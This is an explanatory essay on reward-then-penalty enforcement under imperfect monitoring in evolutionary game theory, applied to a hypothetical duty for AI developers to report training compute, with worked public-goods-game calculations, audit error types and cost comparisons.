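# Reward-then-penalty enforcement under imperfect monitoring, and its use for AI compute reporting

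## Compliance as a cooperation problem

Under reward-then-penalty enforcement, an authority that wants people or firms to follow a rule starts by paying those who comply, while they are few. Once the share of compliers passes a set level, the authority stops the payments and penalises those who still don't comply. The formal version comes from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads when people copy whatever is most successful. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) worked out when such a policy does better than rewards or penalties alone. In practice an authority can rarely see directly who has complied, so it relies on audits, which are sometimes wrong. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

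An authority might apply such a scheme to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring them to report the computing power they use for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Suppose that twenty AI developers must each report every large training run. Reporting takes staff time and legal review, and it creates a risk of leaks. A complete register would help all twenty developers. For example, the authority could use it to spot a dangerous project before it caused an accident that turned the public against the whole industry. But a developer that skipped its own reports would avoid the burden of reporting and still get nearly all of that benefit from the other nineteen developers' reports.

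### The public goods game

The standard model of this situation is the public goods game. Each of n group members decides whether to put a fixed amount c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r, and all n members share it equally, including those who put in nothing. Chen and colleagues mostly use groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 2. If all five contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 10 and each member receives 2, a net gain of 1. If one member doesn't contribute, the pool of 4 becomes 8 and each member receives 1.6. The four contributors then gain 0.6 each, while the member who put in nothing gains 1.6.

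The general case takes one line of algebra. Suppose that k of the other members contribute. A party that also contributes receives rc(k + 1)/n and pays c; a party that does not contribute receives rck/n and pays nothing. The difference is the violator's advantage, D, which is how much more a party earns by violating than by complying when there are no incentives:

D = rck/n − [rc(k + 1)/n − c] = c(1 − r/n)

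With n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1, D is 0.6. D does not depend on k, so the temptation is the same whether everybody else complies or nobody does. A contributor gets back r/n of what it puts in, here 40%, and the rest of the return goes to the others.

The game is a dilemma only when r lies between 1 and n, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains. If r is below 1, the pool shrinks, and the group does best when nobody contributes. If r is above n, each party gets back more than it contributes, so self-interest is enough to make it contribute. Between 1 and n, self-interest leads everyone to contribute nothing and earn 0, although each would earn c(r − 1) if all contributed.

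If all twenty developers share one pool, D rises to 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, because each gets back a smaller fraction of its own contribution. Most of the models instead draw small groups at random from a larger population. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give the exact gap for a population of N parties as D = c[1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))]. For twenty parties in groups of five, D is about 0.68. This is slightly above 0.6 because a complier cannot be its own partner, so violators meet slightly more compliers than compliers do. The difference shrinks as the population grows, and 0.6 is accurate enough for thinking about enforcement.

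### Rewards, penalties and audits

To close the gap, an authority can attach consequences to the choice. A reward is a payment from the authority to a party that complied. A penalty is a payment, or some other loss, that the authority imposes on a party that violated. An audit is a check on a party, which happens with some probability p and ends in a verdict that the party complied or that it did not. The verdict can be wrong in either direction:

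| | Verdict: complied | Verdict: violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Party complied** | Correct: it collects any reward | False alarm (type I error, probability f): it loses the reward or suffers the penalty |
| **Party violated** | Missed violation (type II error, probability m): it collects the reward or escapes the penalty | Correct: it gets no reward and suffers any penalty |

These labels follow *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017), but usage varies enough to cause confusion. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a dictionary survey of the economics of enforcement, discusses mistaken acquittals before mistaken convictions, so its "first type of error" is the missed violation. American financial auditors use "incorrect rejection" when a sample makes sound accounts look wrong, and "incorrect acceptance" when it makes wrong accounts look sound. Under *AS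 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, an incorrect rejection mainly leads to extra work, since further checks would ordinarily correct it. An incorrect acceptance leaves the misstatement in place. An authority that fines after a single audit, with no second look, cannot count on further checks to correct an incorrect rejection.

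According to the same standard, sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor has to start from something like shipping documents. Likewise, an authority that audits only the reports it receives may catch a false figure, but it will never find a training run that nobody reported. To find one, it needs other records that would show the run, such as records of chip purchases or electricity use.

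### Equal incentives, unequal bills

A reward and a penalty of the same size give a party the same incentive to comply. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, who assume a party that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, give the example of a task that costs $99 of effort. The party will do the task if it is promised $100 for doing it or threatened with a $100 penalty for not doing it. In the public goods game with D = 0.6, either a reward or a penalty of 0.7, applied with certainty, makes reporting the better choice.

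The authority's costs depend on how many parties comply, because it pays rewards to compliers and applies penalties to violators. The sociologist Pamela Oliver set this out in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). If the incentive is worth M to each recipient and k of n parties comply, the authority hands out Mk in rewards or M(n − k) in penalties, and the two are equal only when exactly half comply. If M is 0.7 and three of the twenty developers report, rewards total 2.1 and penalties 11.9. If eighteen report, rewards total 12.6 and penalties 1.4. At full compliance, rewards reach their maximum of 14, while penalties go unused and cost only what it takes to keep the threat believable.

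A fine brings money in, but imposing it also costs money, because somebody has to investigate, prove the case and collect. Polinsky and Shavell therefore include a public cost each time the state imposes a fine. The models account for such costs through leverage, the change in a recipient's payoff for each unit the authority spends, written a for rewards and b for penalties. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) gives the cost of delivering an incentive of size θ as θ/a per complier rewarded or θ/b per violator penalised. Rewarding all compliers therefore costs the same as penalising all violators when the compliance rate is a/(a + b). If penalties have one and a half times the leverage of rewards, they become cheaper once more than eight of the twenty developers comply, compared with more than ten when leverage is equal. This calculation assumes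 that the authority knows exactly how many parties comply. With a reporting duty it may not, since a developer that has filed nothing may have had nothing to report.

Oliver's best-known illustration is in a later article, *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives* (1984). An Arts Fund may need contributions from only 5% of the population. It can reward contributors by printing their names in a programme, and it would be "silly and wasteful" to try to punish the other 95%. A strike, by contrast, fails unless nearly everyone joins, so it is efficient to threaten the few who might cross the picket line.

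A reporting duty is probably closer to the strike, because if nineteen of the twenty developers report, the missing run may be the one the authority most needed to know about. But hardly anyone may comply with a new duty at first, and that is when penalties cost the most and rewards the least. This makes it practical to start with rewards and switch to penalties later. Oliver noticed in 1980 that penalties also have a weakness. When compliance is comfortably above the level the group needs, pursuing the last violators is not worth the expense, so enforcement lapses until compliance falls, and then resumes. She saw this cycle in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren.

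### How the parties make up their minds

All of this leaves open how a developer responds to the payoffs, and the literature gives three different answers.

In evolutionary models, parties tend to copy behaviour that earns more. Under the rule that Nguyen and colleagues use, a party compares its earnings with another's and adopts the other's behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. If violators earn 0.6 more than compliers and β = 1, a complier that compares itself with a violator switches about 65% of the time, and a violator that compares itself with a complier about 35%, so compliance tends to decline.

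In one-shot enforcement models, a party violates only if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If the gain is D = 0.6 and error-free audits cover one party in four, the penalty must be at least 2.4 to deter violations.

In a repeated game, a developer may report today to keep the cooperation of others, or the patience of the regulator, tomorrow. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that very rapid progress in AI could weaken this motive by making the game more like a one-shot game.

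Twenty firms with legal departments seem more likely to calculate their best strategy than to copy one another. Results from the evolutionary models may still hold for them, since many depend mainly on which strategy has the higher payoff, but results that rely on gradual copying in a large population should be rechecked for a group this small.

### Where the picture fits a reporting duty

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They argue that responsible AI development can take this form when companies race each other. Several conditions they list as helping cooperation have counterparts in the public goods game. A high shared gain corresponds to a large r, a small gain from not reciprocating corresponds to a small D, and low exposure corresponds to a small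 loss for a party that contributes alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also finds a "classic free-rider problem" in shared safety efforts among self-interested frontier AI firms, all of which would gain from avoiding a disaster that destroyed public trust. The closest case to compute reporting is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which calls anonymised, pooled data on AI incidents a public good. It expresses doubt that developers will voluntarily report near-misses that could hurt their reputation, and concludes that some compulsory disclosure is probably necessary. The comparison with compute reporting is limited, because it is easier to see what a developer learns from a rival's accident than from the size of a rival's training run.

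That difference points to the weakest assumption in the twenty-developer example, which is that the developers themselves gain from a full register. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to reduce them. The benefits of reporting may go to the same outsiders. Suppose that r, counting only what the developers receive, is 0.5. With all twenty in one pool, D is then 0.975, and universal reporting leaves every developer 0.5 worse off than universal silence. The public, which is not a player in the game, could still gain a great deal. The authority's calculation hardly changes, since the incentive must still exceed D. The politics change more, because developers that lose from universal reporting have a reason to resist the duty altogether, whereas those that gain have a reason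 to support enforcement against one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that systems for collecting reports of harmful events may work better for risks that reporters have a shared interest in reporting, or when combined with legal protection for reporters and other incentives.

The game also gives every party the same cost of complying, c. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) raises a serious difficulty for this assumption. In the model, a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders fix the weakness, which benefits the laboratory too. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most from this, so advanced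 laboratories stay silent more often when warnings do make rivals speed up. If compute reports had the same effect, c would be highest for the developers whose runs matter most.

Paying for reports may not solve this, because more warnings can provoke more rivals to accelerate. Over a range of Ding's model, doubling a laboratory's return from warning (its own benefit from the averted accident plus any subsidy) doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes a rival, so the number of provoked accelerations quadruples. Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident on balance when avoiding the accident is the laboratory's only motive, but they may no longer do so when an outside reward is added. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.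 Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed the release schedule of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The model also covers only voluntary, public warnings. A confidential report to an authority should reveal less to rivals, although a leaked compute figure might reveal more about a developer's progress than a hazard warning does.

Finally, the public goods game fixes who is in the group, but real developers can also choose whether to participate. Askell and colleagues observe that private AI companies can generally relocate with ease. In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's analysis, rewards attract compliers into the regulated activity, while penalties discourage entry. A penalty large enough to make all twenty developers report might instead lead two to relocate beyond the authority's reach, leaving eighteen that report.

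## Why rewards come first and penalties second in evolutionary models

Oliver compares rewards and penalties by assuming a fixed size for each incentive and calculating the total cost. In Chen and colleagues' model, the authority instead has a fixed sum to spend on each group, so the size of each reward or penalty depends on how many parties share it.

### A fixed budget shared by many or few

The sum is nd for each group of n parties, where d is the per-head budget. The authority puts a share w of it into rewards and the remaining 1 − w into penalties. Sasaki, Chen and colleagues, in *How ‘First Carrot, Then Stick’ Incentives Promote Cooperation*, state the rule in words: each complier's reward is the budget divided by the number of compliers, and each violator's penalty is the budget divided by the number of violators. If j members of a group comply, and rewards and penalties have leverage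 a and b, the payoffs are:

Complier: rcj/n − c + awnd/j

Violator: rcj/n − b(1 − w)nd/(n − j)

Suppose a group of five has equal leverage (a = b = 1) and d = 0.3, so the authority has 1.5 to spend. If it spends everything on rewards, a lone complier receives 1.5, but five compliers receive only 0.3 each. If it spends everything on penalties, a lone violator loses 1.5, but five violators lose only 0.3 each. With r = 2 and c = 1, the violator's advantage D is 0.6, so the budget is more than enough for one target but only half of what the authority needs for five.

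Compliance then spreads or shrinks according to the replicator equation, a standard description of imitation. It makes the share of each behaviour grow at a rate equal to that behaviour's earnings minus the population average. With only two behaviours it reduces to:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)G(x)

In this equation, x is the compliance rate and G(x) is the advantage violators still have after incentives are applied. Compliance grows when G is negative and shrinks when G is positive. The equation assumes an infinite population that keeps forming new groups at random and an authority that always knows x.

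### Why neither tool is enough alone

Suppose that the authority uses only rewards. A group contains at least one complier with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n, and only then does the authority pay out its nd. The average group has nx compliers. Dividing the average payout by the average number of compliers, and multiplying by the leverage, gives the average reward per complier:

a · nd[1 − (1 − x)^n] / nx = ad[1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)^(n−1)]

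The same steps for penalties give bd[1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1)] per violator. The remaining advantage of violators is therefore:

Rewards alone: G(x) = D − ad·Σ(1 − x)^k

Penalties alone: G(x) = D − bd·Σx^k

Both sums run from k = 0 to n − 1. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, Sasaki (2013) derives the same two sums for a version of the game in which contributors get nothing back from their own contribution, so D equals c.

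With groups of five and d = 0.3, the formulas give these averages, which the authority needs to keep above D = 0.6:

| Compliance rate | Average reward per complier, rewards alone | Average penalty per violator, penalties alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.23 |

Rewards start compliance easily, but each complier's reward shrinks as more parties comply. At this budget, the average reward falls to 0.6 when 48% comply, and compliance stops there. If more parties comply, the reward no longer covers the cost and some give up, while a fall in compliance raises the reward and attracts new compliers. This level is therefore stable, and the population reaches it from any starting point. A bigger budget raises it, but compliance reaches 100% only when a reward shared by everybody still exceeds D, which takes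 a budget of d = D/a = 0.6. When d is below D/(an) = 0.12, the reward is too small to make complying worthwhile even for a lone complier in a group of five.

Penalties, by contrast, are weakest when few comply. At d = 0.3, the penalty each violator bears exceeds 0.6 only when more than 52% comply. Above that rate compliance rises to 100%, and below it compliance falls to zero. Both ends are stable, so the outcome depends on the starting rate, and a new rule that hardly anyone follows ends up with no compliance. To raise compliance from zero with penalties alone, the authority needs d = D/b = 0.6, because each violator bears only d when everybody violates.

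### Finding the switch point

With a mixture of the two tools, the remaining advantage is:

G(x) = D − d[w·a·Σ(1 − x)^k + (1 − w)·b·Σx^k]

The best w at each compliance rate maximizes the bracket, which is a weighted average of the two tools' strengths. A weighted average is largest when all the weight goes to the larger number, so the authority should put everything into rewards when a·Σ(1 − x)^k is larger, and everything into penalties when b·Σx^k is larger. As compliance rises, the reward sum falls steadily from n to 1 and the penalty sum rises steadily from 1 to n. The two strengths therefore cross once, at the switch point, unless one tool has at least n times the leverage of the other, in which case the authority should never use the weaker one.

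With equal leverage the two sums mirror each other and cross at exactly 50%. This is also where the scheme is weakest, since each tool is stronger on its own side of the crossing. If the budget is large enough at the switch point, it is large enough everywhere. For groups of five, both sums equal 1.9375 at 50%, so the authority needs d greater than 0.6/1.9375, or about 0.31. The three policies compare as follows:

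| Per-head budget d | Rewards alone | Penalties alone | Rewards, then penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | No compliance | No compliance | No compliance |
| 0.12 to 0.31 | Partial compliance | None or full, depending on the start | Partial or full, depending on the start |
| 0.31 to 0.6 | Partial compliance | None or full, depending on the start | Full compliance |
| Above 0.6 | Full compliance | Full compliance | Full compliance |

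At d = 0.3, with a budget just below the required level, rewards raise compliance to 48%, but penalties can raise it further only once it reaches 52%, so it stalls. Raising the budget by about 3% closes this gap, and the population then reaches full compliance.

Chen and colleagues note that penalties often have more leverage than rewards in practice. With b = 1.5, the switch point falls to about 38% and the necessary budget falls to about 0.25, compared with 0.4 for penalties alone and still 0.6 for rewards alone. The switch point does not depend on the budget or on r, so an authority can set it without knowing how valuable compliance is to the group. When leverage is unequal, however, it depends on group size. With b = 1.5, it is 20% for pairs, 38% for groups of five, and close to 40% for very large groups, which is the rate a/(a + b) at which rewards and penalties cost the same. Writers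 in law and economics reach a similar 50% rule for equal leverage by comparing costs alone.

### What "optimal" means

Chen and colleagues prove that the switching policy makes violators' remaining advantage as small as possible at every compliance rate, and that no other division of the same budget makes compliance grow faster. The proof covers gradual shifts from rewards to penalties as well as sudden ones, provided the population mixes at random.

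That claim is only about speed. An authority could always split its budget evenly between rewards and penalties and still reach full compliance with the same budget of 0.31. At 50% compliance, money has the same effect whether it is spent on rewards or penalties, so the split makes no difference. At every other compliance rate, the even split has a stronger effect than it does at 50%. But the even split is slower. With d = 0.31 and 10% complying, compliance grows more than three times as fast when the authority spends everything on rewards. With an even split, the authority would also keep paying half its budget in rewards forever, even after reaching full compliance.

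"Optimal" also does not mean cheapest. At 10% compliance and d = 0.31, the average reward is about 1.27, twice what is needed to outweigh D. An authority could instead spend just over 0.6 on each recipient, rewarding compliers until compliance reaches 50% and penalising violators after that. Its spending would peak at about 0.3 per head, at 50% compliance, but compliance would grow more slowly. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) look for the mixed scheme that secures a given level of cooperation at the lowest cost in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*.

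In an earlier version of their article, Chen and colleagues judge the policies by two measures. Effectiveness is the range of conditions under which full cooperation is certain. Efficiency is the total cost and time needed to reach full cooperation, or to restore it after one party defects. The switching policy had the lowest total cost for both tasks, but all three policies took similar amounts of time.

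With a single violator in the population, restoring compliance through rewards alone costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as through penalties or the switching policy, and the ratio grows in proportion to population size. An authority that relies on rewards has to pay every group to keep the violator's group in line, whereas one that relies on penalties spends money only where the violator is. Penalties also need a smaller budget, because a lone violator in a group of five bears the group's whole budget. Removing that violator takes a per-head budget of 0.12 with penalties and 0.6 with rewards.

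If the population starts with one complier, using penalties alone costs about as much as using rewards alone, or slightly more. Switching from rewards to penalties costs considerably less than either, because the authority spends almost nothing on rewards while compliers are rare and almost nothing on penalties once violators are rare.

### Neighbours instead of strangers

Many populations do not mix randomly, so Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 parties on a square grid. Each party plays with its four nearest neighbours and tends to copy those who earn more. The authority rewards or penalises parties in each neighbourhood according to the local compliance rate.

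When the grid started with a single complier, r = 2 and a budget of d = 0.22, rewards alone produced scattered islands of compliers among violators, but never full compliance. Penalties alone, at a much higher budget of 0.75, produced one solid cluster that grew until it covered the grid. The switching policy achieved full compliance at 0.22, below the 0.31 needed in a randomly mixing population. Rewards first created the scattered islands. Once an island became dense enough, the authority switched to penalties there, and the island filled in and spread. Chen and colleagues call this penalty phase a "booster stage". An authority that acted on neighbourhood compliance rates established full cooperation more readily than one that used a single rate for the whole grid.

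There is no proof that a sudden switch is best on the grid, and the simulations are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. The article's gradual rule sets the reward share equal to the compliance rate, w = x. The authority therefore relies on penalties when compliance is rare and on rewards when it is common, which is the reverse of the policy the rule is supposed to make more gradual. In a randomly mixing population, this rule would need d = 0.6, no better than a single tool. The natural gradual alternative, w = 1 − x, would need only d = 0.31, the same as the sudden switch. Phasing rewards out this way is slower than stopping them all at once, but on these equations it does not require a larger budget.

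Chen and colleagues also tried eight neighbours instead of four, a smaller population, parties that update one at a time, and a different imitation rule, and none of these changed the results qualitatively. Making all parties share the cost of the incentives equally, through an entrance fee or poll tax, left the dynamics exactly as before because compliers and violators pay the same. When they varied the switch point on the grid, about 50% remained the best choice for equal leverage. In the randomly mixing model, an authority that waits until 60% to switch needs a budget of about 0.36 rather than 0.31.

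The results also stayed qualitatively the same when individuals and the authority made errors in perceiving what others did or in carrying out their own decisions. This offers some reassurance about occasional mistakes, but the main text gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how many mistaken audits such a policy can withstand.

### Must the penalties grow?

The switching policy gets much of its power from the assumption that a fixed budget is divided among fewer and fewer violators. With d = 0.31, the last violator in a group of five faces a penalty of 1.55, more than two and a half times D, which is 0.6. Real penalties often have a legal maximum. If the maximum is 0.7, the last violator still has reason to comply, because the penalty exceeds D. But at 50% compliance the cap lowers the average penalty from 0.60 to 0.53, which is too weak just when the authority needs to switch to penalties.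 Rewards at this budget also fall below 0.6 once slightly more than half comply, so continuing them for longer would not help, and the authority would need a larger budget.

Chen and colleagues also ran a variant in which the incentive is no longer inversely proportional to the number of recipients, and again found no qualitative change. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues tested three more specific alternatives in the earlier article cited for this variant, *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*: a cap on individual penalties, a rule that penalizes only one violator per group as an example, and an authority that has less time to find violators because it needs time to deal with each one it catches. In the last case, the average penalty in a group of m participants, v of them violators, is proportional to md/(A + Bv), where A and B are positive constants.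 Their conclusions held under all three alternatives, but in each case the expected penalty still rises as the number of violators falls.

A fixed-size incentive would change the results more. A reward or penalty of 0.7 exceeds D at every compliance rate, so compliance would not stall and the outcome would not depend on the starting rate. Either tool would work alone, and the only reason to switch would be to save money.

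Growing penalties also require an authority that can find the violators. Suppose it has the staff to audit six of the twenty AI developers each year and picks them at random. Each violator then has a 30% chance of being audited, whether there are fifteen violators or one. The authority can focus on the last few violators only if it has some idea who they are, and a developer that hides a training run gives it little evidence.

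### Twenty firms that can count

One developer among twenty can change which tool the authority uses, which no single party can do in an infinite population. Suppose that all twenty share one pool, so that D is 0.9, and that the authority has 10 units to spend. It rewards reporters as long as no more than ten developers report, and penalises the silent ones if eleven or more do. With ten reporting, each receives a reward of 1 and has no reason to stop. If an eleventh developer reported, it would end the rewards, so it would lose 0.9 and receive nothing. If it stays silent, the authority remains in its reward phase and imposes no penalty. Reporting therefore stops at ten, although the budget is larger than the 9 units that the formula for equal leverage gives.

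Firms that copy successful rivals might pass this point by accident, but firms with legal departments would probably notice it. The authority can remove the immediate trap by announcing in advance whether it will use rewards or penalties for the whole coming year, based on last year's compliance. In a penalty year, the developer that files the eleventh report then avoids a penalty of 1. Developers that look several years ahead could still withhold reports to keep the rewards coming.

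### The same order without an authority

Starting with rewards does not require a central budget. In *Incentives and Opportunism*, Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) studied a population whose members reward and punish one another. Members meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to help the other, the recipient. The recipient can then reward help, punish a refusal, do both, or do neither. Rewarding and punishing both lower the recipient's own payoff.

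Offering incentives lowers a recipient's payoff, so recipients have a reason to do it only if donors respond. Some donors are opportunists who adjust to the recipient's reputation, but they know that reputation only with probability μ, the information level. When they don't know it, some opportunists refuse to help and others help. Hilbe and Sigmund let successful strategies spread by imitation and asked how a population in which donors refuse by default and nobody offers incentives could come to help.

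Let h be the value of help to the recipient, s what the recipient loses by giving a reward or a punishment, with s less than h, and μ the share of donors who know how the recipient will respond. A recipient who punishes gains h from each donor who knows about the threat and loses s on each donor who doesn't know and so refuses. The average gain is μh − (1 − μ)s, which is positive only if μ is above s/(h + s). A recipient who rewards loses s only after receiving help, so the average gain is μ(h − s), which is positive whenever μ is above zero. When few donors help, a recipient who rewards seldom loses s, while one who punishes loses it at every refusal. In such a population, punishment has the higher average gain only when μ exceeds 1/2.

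Once rewards have become common, opportunists who help by default do better than those who refuse by default, so helping spreads. Rewarding then becomes a burden, because rewarders have to reward nearly everyone, while punishers get the same help and rarely have to punish. Punishers therefore replace rewarders. This leaves everybody worse off if donors gain more from a reward than recipients lose by giving it, because a population of rewarders then earns more than a population of punishers.

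Rewards can also fail before punishers arrive. If μ is below s/h, a recipient in a population that helps by default does better by offering nothing than by rewarding, so rewards fade, help fades after them, and the cycle begins again. Punishers can break into this cycle if μ is above s/2h. In the main example, h is 4 and s is 2, which gives three ranges:

- Above an information level of 1/3, punishment can establish cooperation without any help from rewards.
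- Between 1/4 and 1/3, rewards have to come first, and punishment then takes over.
- Below 1/4, a large population may go round the cycle indefinitely.

In a small population, random experimentation usually ends the cycle, and rewards make it end much sooner. With 100 players and no information, a new strategy displaced refusal without incentives after about 500 random changes of strategy when players could reward, and after almost 500,000 when they could not. This advantage disappeared as information improved.

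Hilbe and Sigmund's model keeps the size of each reward and punishment constant, so its order of rewards first and punishments second does not depend on a budget that concentrates on the last violators. The order depends only on rewarding taking few resources when compliance is rare, and punishing taking few when compliance is common. The model is therefore valuable support for the result of Chen and colleagues. However, its information level measures how well a party knows what consequences to expect, not how well an authority can see who complied. A new regulator that has never fined anyone has a low information level even if its audits are perfect.

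In a population where everyone complies, nobody has to punish, so nobody can build a reputation for punishing. Occasional mistakes can help by giving punishers a chance to show that they will punish. Hilbe and Sigmund found their results essentially unchanged when donors occasionally failed to give help they had intended to give.

Both models concern what an authority or a partner ought to do, but in laboratory experiments people tend to turn to punishment when contributions fall rather than when they rise.

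### If parties can leave

In the models so far, every party has to take part. Sasaki and colleagues added a third choice, staying out and earning nothing. Those who enter pay a fee, and each contribution benefits only the other participants, so D equals c. In the main example, groups have up to five members, r is 3, c is 1 and the fee is 0.5.

Without incentives, the population cycles through compliance, violation and non-participation. When everyone complies, a participant does better by violating, so violation spreads. Once everyone violates, each participant loses the fee and does better by leaving. After nearly everyone has left, a few compliers who find each other do better than those outside, and participation recovers until violators return.

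Penalties can stop this cycle with a surprisingly small budget. The budget per head only has to exceed c/n (0.2 here), the point above which a lone violator in a full group of five would do better by complying. If participation were compulsory, penalties alone would need a budget of 1 to guarantee full compliance, and the switching policy would need about 0.52. With free exit, violators drive each other out, compliers return once participation has collapsed, and the penalty keeps violators from following them, so the authority doesn't have to convert a whole population of violators. Compliance can swing widely along the way, and at low budgets the process may need small chance disturbances to start, but it ends in full compliance from any starting point.

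Rewards work hardly any better when parties are free to leave. Full compliance still takes a budget of 1, and at budgets between 0.2 and about 0.28 the result is worse than under compulsory participation, because everyone opts out. So where parties can leave, penalties alone can secure full compliance on a smaller budget than a scheme that begins with rewards.

This turns the effect that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe, in which penalties discourage entry, into an advantage, but only because parties that leave do no harm in the model. They give up the activity, earn nothing, and come back when the compliers are doing well. An AI developer that moves out of an authority's reach can carry on training models there. The compliers' return also depends on a group of them earning more than the entry fee, which requires (r − 1)c to exceed that fee. If developers get back less from a full register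 than it costs them to report, as in the earlier example with r = 0.5, no positive fee meets this condition, so they would leave and have no reason to return.

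## What rewards, penalties and audits cost

Enforcing a rule has three costs. The authority pays for incentives, which include both the rewards and the work of imposing penalties. It also pays for audits to find out who complied. The third cost is the harm from violations that continue, which falls mostly on outsiders and never appears in the authority's accounts. Oliver and Chen and colleagues compare only the cost of incentives and assume that the authority learns who complied for free.

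### The cheapest incentive in a small population

Chance matters more among twenty developers than in the infinite population of the replicator equation. One developer may copy another that is doing worse, and a violator may appear long after everyone has started to comply. Duong and colleagues therefore model the number of compliers, j, as a random walk between 0 and N, the number of parties. At each step, one party compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's behaviour, under the same imitation rule that Nguyen and colleagues use. The walk ends when all parties or none comply, and a new one begins when a single party changes its behaviour at random. In the model, these random changes are so rare that each walk ends before the next begins.

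Unlike the authority in Chen and colleagues' model, this one fixes the size of the incentive, θ, and lets the bill vary. With j compliers, each step costs θj/a for rewards or θ(N − j)/b for penalties. A hybrid scheme uses whichever is cheaper at the time, so its expected cost over a whole walk is:

E(θ) = θ · Σ V(j) · min(j/a, (N − j)/b)

The sum runs from j = 1 to N − 1, and V(j) is the expected number of steps with exactly j compliers. For rewards alone, j/a replaces the minimum, and for penalties alone, (N − j)/b replaces it.

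The authority looks for the θ that makes this cost as low as possible while securing a required level of cooperation, ω. That level sets a floor under the incentive:

θ ≥ D + ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [(N − 1)β]

The population in this model is nearly always uniform, so ω = 0.9 means that all twenty developers comply 90% of the time and none comply the rest of the time, not that eighteen of the twenty comply.

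The floor also depends on β, the intensity of selection, which measures how strongly developers respond to earnings. For twenty developers in groups of five (D = 0.68), 90% cooperation requires an incentive of 0.80 when β is 1. The required incentive falls to 0.70 when developers respond strongly (β = 10) and rises to 1.84 when they hardly respond (β = 0.1).

When β is low, the smallest sufficient incentive costs the least, but above a critical value of β, a larger incentive can cost less in total. In a very large population, the expected cost of an incentive θ is proportional to θ[1 + e^(−β|θ − D|)]. The bracket equals 2 when the incentive only just offsets D, because compliance then drifts up and down while the authority keeps paying. It falls towards 1 as the incentive gives compliers a clear advantage and this drift ends sooner. With D = 0.6, raising θ from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the total by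 about a quarter when β = 10, but raises it by about a fifth when β = 1.

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, by Duong and Han, found the same effect with only three parties and rewards alone. At β = 10, the smallest reward that secures 70% cooperation is about 1.94, and the expected total cost is 26.4. Raising the reward to 2.16 lowers the total to 25.6.

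### Rewards, penalties or both

Duong and Han show that penalties cost less than rewards when the two tools have equal leverage and the authority wants cooperation more than half the time. An incentive above D pushes compliance up, so the population spends more time with few violators to penalise. Rewards cost less if the authority would accept less than 50% cooperation and selection is not too strong.

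The hybrid never costs more than either tool alone, and it costs less than both unless one tool has at least N − 1 times the leverage of the other (nineteen times for twenty developers). How much it saves depends on how the walks begin. The following totals come from the cost formula, with twenty developers, equal leverage, β = 1 and 90% cooperation. They add up payments over every step of the walk, so their absolute size means little, but their ratios are informative.

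| How walks begin | Rewards alone | Penalties alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a lone complier, half with a lone violator | 1,148 | 1,091 | 420 |
| 10% with a lone complier, 90% with a lone violator | 1,332 | 488 | 303 |

Duong and colleagues use the first assumption for their main results, but the second matches a population that complies 90% of the time. The hybrid saves 62% compared with penalties alone under the first assumption, and 38% under the second. The formula also understates the cost of rewards because it leaves out the periods of full compliance, when rewards cost the most.

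The hybrid switches from rewards to penalties at a compliance rate of a/(a + b). The model assumes that this switch is abrupt, and Duong and colleagues do not compare it with a gradual one. One argument for an abrupt switch is that an incentive of size θ has the same effect on behaviour whether it comes as a reward, a penalty or a mixture, so the authority may as well use only the cheaper tool. Near the switch point, however, the difference in cost is small. With nine of twenty developers complying, rewards cost 9θ and penalties 11θ, and an authority that delivered a quarter of the incentive as a penalty would pay 9.5θ. The results are therefore good evidence for switching near the middle, but only weak evidence for switching abruptly. An authority that has to estimate j also loses little by switching gradually.

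Rewards have to be larger if they end without penalties taking their place. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) studies rewards that stop once more than t parties comply. If the authority stops at ten of the twenty developers and does nothing afterwards, the reward that secures 90% cooperation rises from 0.80 to 1.52, because it has to make up for the half of the range in which the authority offers nothing.

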